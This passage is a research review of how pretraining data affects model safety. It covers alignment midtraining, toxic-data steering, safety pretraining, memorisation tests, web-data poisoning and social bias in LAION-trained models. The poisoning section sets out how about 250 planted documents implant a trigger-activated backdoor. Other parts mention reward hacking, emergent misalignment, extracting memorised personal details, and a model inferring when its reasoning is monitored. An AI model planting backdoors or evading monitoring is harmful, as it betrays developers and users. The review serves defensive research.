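Documents may matter most when later training doesn't determine a model's motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models learned different values from identical fine-tuning because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) that this effect can be fragile. They invented a task in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

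The researchers then replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheaper crew won, contrary to the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Warstadt and colleagues' language models were similarly sensitive to a small share of clear examples when choosing between grammar and surface features. Ambiguous examples fit both motives, so only the clear ones indicate which to follow.

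Documents were also a weak substitute for examples of individual rules. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, a model trained on documents about the charter followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the same model without the documents. For the other five clauses, fine-tuning was enough without the documents. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the task is far simpler than real ethical choices.

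Documents about AI have also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues report that their documents did not help, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same for about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with being aligned.

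### Adding toxic posts to a clean corpus

If training on text about misaligned AI can make good behaviour easier to teach, training on toxic text, which developers commonly filter out, might too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter language models on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in steps of 5 percentage points from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% to 25.7 billion at 25%.

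Their reason for expecting a benefit concerns how a network stores features. A network usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from informality, so the model becomes stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

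Li and colleagues tested how frequency affects this overlap by training tiny transformers on 12 artificial sequences that had to share four dimensions. When some sequences were rare in the training data, their features were more entangled than those of the other sequences. The difference shrank as the rare sequences became more common. This result is consistent with the link Merullo and colleagues found between frequency and linear representations.

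In the language models, Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to each attention head, a small component of a transformer layer, to separate toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic text than in the model with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. Toxicity was therefore easier to separate linearly in the model with toxic text. This isn't direct evidence that the toxicity direction overlapped less with others, which they measured only in the tiny models.

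### How easily the toxicity came out

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried an instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic classifier rated the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, from 0 to 100. Each cell in the table gives the number for the model trained on clean text, then the number for the one trained with 10% toxic text.

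| Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
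| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic if it received no treatment. After any of the treatments, the model was less toxic than the one trained on clean text. This reduction in toxicity was large with DPO and steering but less than 3 points with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit began to shrink beyond about 10% to 15% toxic text.

Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with toxic text, but by only 0.28 in the model trained without it. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the first model, steering should have done less damage to its ordinary writing. The first model still had the better trade-off, because weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the other model, at least on ToxiGen, and at a much lower loss. Its advantage may therefore come as much from a more accurate toxic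 direction as from less overlap with other features.

4chan also differs from C4 in style, with short, informal posts in place of web pages. Adding the same amount of polite forum text instead would test whether the toxicity itself made the difference. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

### Filtering, rewriting and labelling

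In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of harmful text without training on it in its original form. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to add context. For example, a web page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The researchers turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into articles on why such requests are wrong.

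The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all went through the same safety training. Because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
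| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But filtering also removed harmless facts and variety, and they didn't compare it with removing the same number of documents at random. The later gains were larger and came from text that demonstrates or explains good responses. Unlike the 4chan experiment, they don't show that raw harmful text is useful.

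Labelling reduced the rate to about 8%. The researchers inserted a special marker throughout the harmful passages and never in safe text. While the model writes, a search procedure can drop the candidate sentences most likely to lead to the marker, so part of the reduction may come from the search. The rate was about 30% when the marker was introduced only in fine-tuning, so learning the label early seems to matter.

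### The order in which a model meets good and bad examples

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, varied when each kind of example appeared in training. Their first models were two-layer transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, using four examples to infer which one to copy. Balanced training kept both tasks equally common throughout, while imbalanced training began with one task at 90% of the data and steadily reduced it to 50%.

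The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models from balanced training also often refused the task they were supposed to keep doing, while those from imbalanced training rarely did.

To find out why, the researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer. After balanced training, accuracy fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both depended on the same component. After imbalanced training, it fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other. These models had learned the tasks one after the other and stored them in partly separate places, so fine-tuning could change one without changing the other. However, only 22 of the 100 models from balanced training had learned both tasks well enough to be included, while all 100 from imbalanced training had.

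A second experiment is more relevant to harmful text. The models learned an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". In balanced training, the share of sentences that broke the rules stayed at 40%. In imbalanced training, it rose from 5% to 80%, though the total number of rule-breaking sentences was about the same. All the models then trained on correct sentences only.

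After training, the models almost never broke a rule when writing freely, whichever training they had received. But when the researchers prompted them with a sentence that triggered a particular rule, the models from imbalanced training were less likely to break it. These models also relied more on the first layer to connect the name with the job. Models that rarely break rules in their ordinary output can therefore still differ in how reliably they follow a rule when a prompt triggers it.

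In this setting, a model that learns good behaviour first can be easier to correct, even if it is later trained on many bad examples. Bruijns and colleagues say they don't know whether this holds in large models, which learn a huge number of overlapping tasks. Tice and colleagues' results don't show the same advantage for starting early. Before post-training, documents about aligned AI had changed the model more when they came at the end of pretraining.

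### Why facts and behaviour respond differently to filtering

O'Brien and colleagues suspected in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering may work for precise facts but not for tendencies, and these experiments suggest why. Developers who remove dangerous facts only want the model to fail at tasks that require them, but when they shape its behaviour, they want it to respond well.

Bad behaviour also depends less on rare details than dangerous knowledge does. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it can comply with a harmful request because it has learned to follow instructions. Filtering out examples of such behaviour makes it less common in the model's output but doesn't remove the abilities that produce it. Filtering may also weaken the model's representation of what makes a request harmful, which later training depends on to teach the model when to refuse.

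A model doesn't always need to have seen harmful text to learn which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse questions on the whole subject that was missing from its training data. But that approach is less useful for telling a threat from a news report about one, since both use familiar words.

Many documents also contain both facts and examples of behaviour. A forum thread where one person teaches another to make a weapon contains a recipe and an example of harmful help. A developer could delete the recipe and rewrite the rest as a refusal. The same distinction between facts and behaviour applies to text about AI. Tice and colleagues favour adding stories in which an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. They would still consider filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use these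 to work out when it is being watched.

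## Memorised data, planted data and social bias as corpora grow

Developers can filter or rewrite harmful documents only if they find them. A web corpus contains private details, passages from copyrighted books, abusive captions and possibly documents that someone planted to change a model's behaviour. Making the corpus larger may dilute the harm if it depends on the material's share of the corpus rather than on the number of times the material appears.

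### Testing what a language model has memorised

A low loss on a passage doesn't prove that a model memorised it, since the passage may just be easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by inserting texts into a web corpus, including book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so a consistent difference between texts with 16 copies and texts with none must come from the copies.

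They tested memorisation in three ways. Suppose an inserted biography gives a woman's birthplace, university and email address.

- They measure the model's loss on the biography, which should be lower if the model trained on it.
- They offer several universities and check whether the model's loss is lowest for the right one.
- They give the model the start of the biography and check whether it writes the right university.

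Different tests can detect memorisation at different numbers of copies. For Wikipedia passages, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss showed memorisation after 4 copies, but a test of whether the model could reproduce the passage showed it only after 16.

How much an attacker can extract also depends on what they already know. After 16 copies, the same model supplied missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the other facts in the biography, but with much lower accuracy when it contained only the name. With the chat logs, the model did little better than chance at choosing which of ten personality descriptions matched a user. When asked instead which of ten usernames matched a description, its best accuracy was 34%. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model has memorised nothing.

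### Copies, corpus size and timing

*Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication, summarises two older studies of how repeated text affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages from a corpus reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, according to another study that *Merlin* cites.

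Wei and colleagues tested whether a larger corpus reduces memorisation by inserting the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and training models on each. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when models were trained on the larger corpus. Memorisation therefore depends on a text's share of the corpus as well as on how many times it appears.

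Forgetting probably explains much of the dilution, because a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between copies. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them, but when the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that had seen them throughout. Based on the Pythia family of models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) proposes that training on other text changes the parameters in ways that conflict with what the model learned from a duplicated sequence, so the model needs more copies to retain it.

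Wei and colleagues recommend larger corpora and placing sensitive text early in training. But they kept the number of copies of each text fixed as the corpus grew, and in practice that number varies. If a developer collects five times as many web pages and a leaked document appears on five times as many of them, it still makes up the same share of the corpus. Developers also tend to train larger models on larger corpora, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models did. A larger corpus therefore reduces memorisation most for a text that appears only once or twice and isn't being copied to more pages.

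Deduplication also has limits, because models can memorise a fact without seeing the same wording twice. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of the biographies with paraphrases, models could still supply the personal details. With many copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

Memorisation can also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare corpora. A single copy of a test question among 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The models mostly did no better on new questions from the same benchmarks, so the higher scores came from memorising particular answers.

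### Memorisation in image models

An image model that outputs only a vector can't output its training data, so researchers need indirect tests for memorisation. Meehan and colleagues proposed one in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023). They give the model a crop that shows only the background of a training photograph, such as the sand in a picture of a dog on a beach. They then look at labelled images with similar vectors. If these show dogs, the model may have memorised that the photograph contained a dog.

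The amount of this "déjà vu" memorisation depends on the training method. It was much weaker with BYOL than with VICReg and Barlow Twins, and Meehan and colleagues leave the reason open. Unlike BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins have an explicit spreading term in the loss, which might encourage a model to keep details of individual images, but the comparison doesn't test this.

Different tests of memorisation can also rank the same methods differently. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) scored memorisation separately for each image. Masked autoencoders scored lower than other methods on this measure but much higher on the déjà vu test. The paper suggests that predicting hidden patches teaches an autoencoder strong links between parts of the background and the objects that usually appear with them. The déjà vu test may then count a general association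 between sand and dogs as a memory of one picture.

To control for such associations in CLIP, researchers used a second model that had never seen the image-caption pair, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes. They used each model to retrieve public images from the caption, then counted how many objects from the original picture appeared in them. They measured memorisation by how many more of these objects appeared in the first model's results than in the second's. CLIP can memorise objects that the caption never mentions. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model might memorise, such as their arrangement, and proposes a measure that uses the model's output vectors directly. Reducing memorisation made CLIP less useful in the déjà vu experiments, but not in those of *Captured by Captions*.

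There is little evidence on the effect of corpus size. Both image-model scores were higher on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, than on ImageNet. This is consistent with dilution, but CIFAR-10's pictures are also tiny and cover only ten classes, which could also explain the difference. An experiment like *Hubble* that inserted the same pictures into corpora of different sizes would be more informative.

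### A fixed number of planted documents

Someone who publishes text on the web can try to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

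Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, counting three runs of each setup. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the rise was more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

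The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents the attack would have needed for each model if it required a fixed share of the corpus, equal to that of 250 documents in the smallest model's corpus.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
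| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

250 documents were enough for all four. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so the required number could still have risen somewhat with size. But even a rise from just over 100 to 250 would be small compared with the almost 22-fold growth of the corpus.

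This seems to contradict the dilution in *Hubble*. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with corpus size, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the attack worked about equally well when they trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

The two experiments also differ in what the model has to learn. All the planted documents teach the same simple response to the same trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the response. A private biography consists of ordinary names, places and dates, and other training text keeps changing what the model predicts after them. The method of measurement could also matter. *Hubble* tracks gradual changes from a single copy upwards. The 250 planted documents are close to the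 top of *Hubble*'s range, where an effect may be strong enough to count as a success in either corpus.

Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in.

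The experiments tested simple behaviours and don't show that a pretraining backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers planted examples in fine-tuning data, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Planted text can also do general damage, and that depends on its share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and finds approximately

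Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a,

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, a corpus 20 times as large with the same number of corrupted tokens would suffer a twentieth of the damage. A larger corpus can therefore protect a model's ordinary writing without protecting it from a backdoor.

### Why more data need not reduce social bias

Social bias often comes from proportions in the data, which don't change when more data is collected from the same source. If 90 of the 100 pictures captioned "criminal" in a corpus show men, and a corpus five times as large has 450 men among 500, the model gets more examples of the same association.

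To measure such ratios, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the corpus's pictures. Men, and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern, were linked with crime more often than their numbers would predict. A straight-line fit to how often each gender appeared with particular caption words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Only retraining on a corpus with different ratios would show how much of that bias the ratios cause. The race labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators often disagreed about them.

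Including more languages doesn't necessarily reduce social bias either. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that young adults, White people and men were over-represented in both the English and the multilingual parts of a later LAION corpus. The multilingual part had more older people and more racial variety, but a larger gap between men and women.

### Audits of a growing corpus

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared samples of captions from LAION-400M and its English successor, LAION-2B-en. A classifier flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second as hateful, targeted or aggressive, a relative increase of about 15% (they report a cautious minimum of 12%). The estimated number of such captions across the full datasets rose from about 1.2 million to 8 million.

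Growth alone may not explain why the larger corpus was worse. LAION's creators kept an image only if CLIP scored its similarity to its caption above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger corpus. Birhane and colleagues point this out, and suggest that the larger collection may also have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of the web. The audit therefore shows that this corpus got worse as it grew, but it doesn't show that every corpus would.

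A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested CLIP models on standardised photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt. The models had to match each face with one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. The table gives the percentage of faces labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M, then by those trained on LAION-2B-en. The two ViT-B models have about 150 million parameters, and ViT-L has 428 million.

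| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 / 80 | 89 / 49 | 12 / 77 |
| Latino men | 98 / 51 | 84 / 38 | 2 / 71 |
| White men | 89 / 33 | 63 / 27 | 8 / 61 |
| Asian men | 89 / 10 | 42 / 10 | 0 / 29 |
| Black women | 81 / 8 | 44 / 33 | 21 / 41 |
| White women | 9 / 1 | 13 / 21 | 2 / 23 |

With more data, the smaller models mostly used the label "criminal" less often, while the larger model used it much more often. An earlier preprint, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), had reported only an increase. Bias can grow even when a model uses the label less. In ViT-B/32, the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 points to 46 because use of the label fell much faster for White men.

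In ViT-L, the probability of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the increase was mostly a shift from one offensive label to another. For White women, by contrast, the probability of "human being" fell by 56 points.

Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, wording or models could easily reverse such results. Judging by the names of the released models, those trained on LAION-2B-en also saw more examples during training, about 32 to 34 billion compared with about 13 billion for the others. The test is still good evidence that more web data didn't reliably remove the bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues that also found stronger gender and racial skew in models trained on the larger corpus.

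### The case for uncurated images

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) reports results that seem to conflict with these audits. Researchers at Meta trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on a billion random public Instagram images, without labels or captions. A sample of the images came from 192 countries. The researchers report that their model was fairer, less biased and less harmful than supervised models and models trained on ImageNet.

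The claim is plausible, since ImageNet covers people and places unevenly. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that men aged 15 to 29 are the largest group of people in it, and that models trained on it do poorly on pictures from non-Western countries. Their finding and that of the LAION audits can both be true, because Goyal and colleagues compared one source with another, whereas the audits compared a smaller and a larger corpus from the same source.

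The absence of captions may matter as much as the variety of images. A model that never trained on the word "criminal" can't connect it to a face, although it may still represent some groups less accurately than others. Someone who later adds labels or text can also add the association. Model size also complicates the comparison. Goyal and colleagues used a very large model because they expected a small one to learn mainly the most common concepts in an uneven corpus. To find out whether geographical variety makes a model fairer, researchers would have to train the same model separately on two equally large sets of images, one from a few countries and one from many.

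### Filters that remove some people more than others

Curation can itself introduce bias. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that keeps an image if CLIP scores it as a close match to its caption. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of data associated with LGBTQ+ people, women and non-Western regions, and favoured sites that sell pictures, such as stock-photo agencies. It also let some sexually explicit images through. As in DINOv3's curation, gaps in the training data of the model used to select images can carry over into the new corpus.

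Text filters cause similar problems. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), open training corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, a variety of English. The paper cites earlier evidence that the blocked-word list used to clean C4 disproportionately removes text in this variety.

A developer might accept such losses if the filter removed mostly harmful text, but a quality filter may not do that. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters trained to recognise high-quality documents left most toxic text in place. They also removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and the paper argues that this wasn't a side effect of removing harmful text. CLIP filtering removed more data about women than about men, so which group loses more data depends on the filter.

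Filtering only the images or only the captions in a dataset can miss harm in the other. In LAION-2B-en, about 6% of the captions on images that a classifier flagged as unsafe were probably hateful. Among images that passed, about 0.24% of captions were also probably hateful, and some of these accompanied inoffensive images.

### Models trained on children's recordings

Orhan, Aw, Feng and their colleagues measured recognition, motion and language in their experiments with SAYCam and BabyView, but not memorisation, the effects of planted data or social bias. Their results therefore don't show whether a small, natural corpus makes a model safer in these respects.

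These corpora record identifiable families at home, and memorisation could well be worse because training repeats the data many times. The BERT model in *EgoBabyVLM* trains for up to 300 passes, so it could train on a sentence about a child's school more often than *Hubble*'s models trained on their most repeated texts, with far less unrelated text between repetitions. Researchers could apply *Hubble*'s method here by inserting invented names and addresses into the transcripts before training.

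Planted data should be less of a concern, because strangers can't add recordings the way they can publish web pages. Bias is harder to predict. Family conversation probably contains less abuse than web captions, but a few dozen households, most with a highly educated parent, cover a narrow range of people. A model trained on these recordings might learn fewer stereotypes and still be worse at telling apart faces or accents that were rare in its training data.
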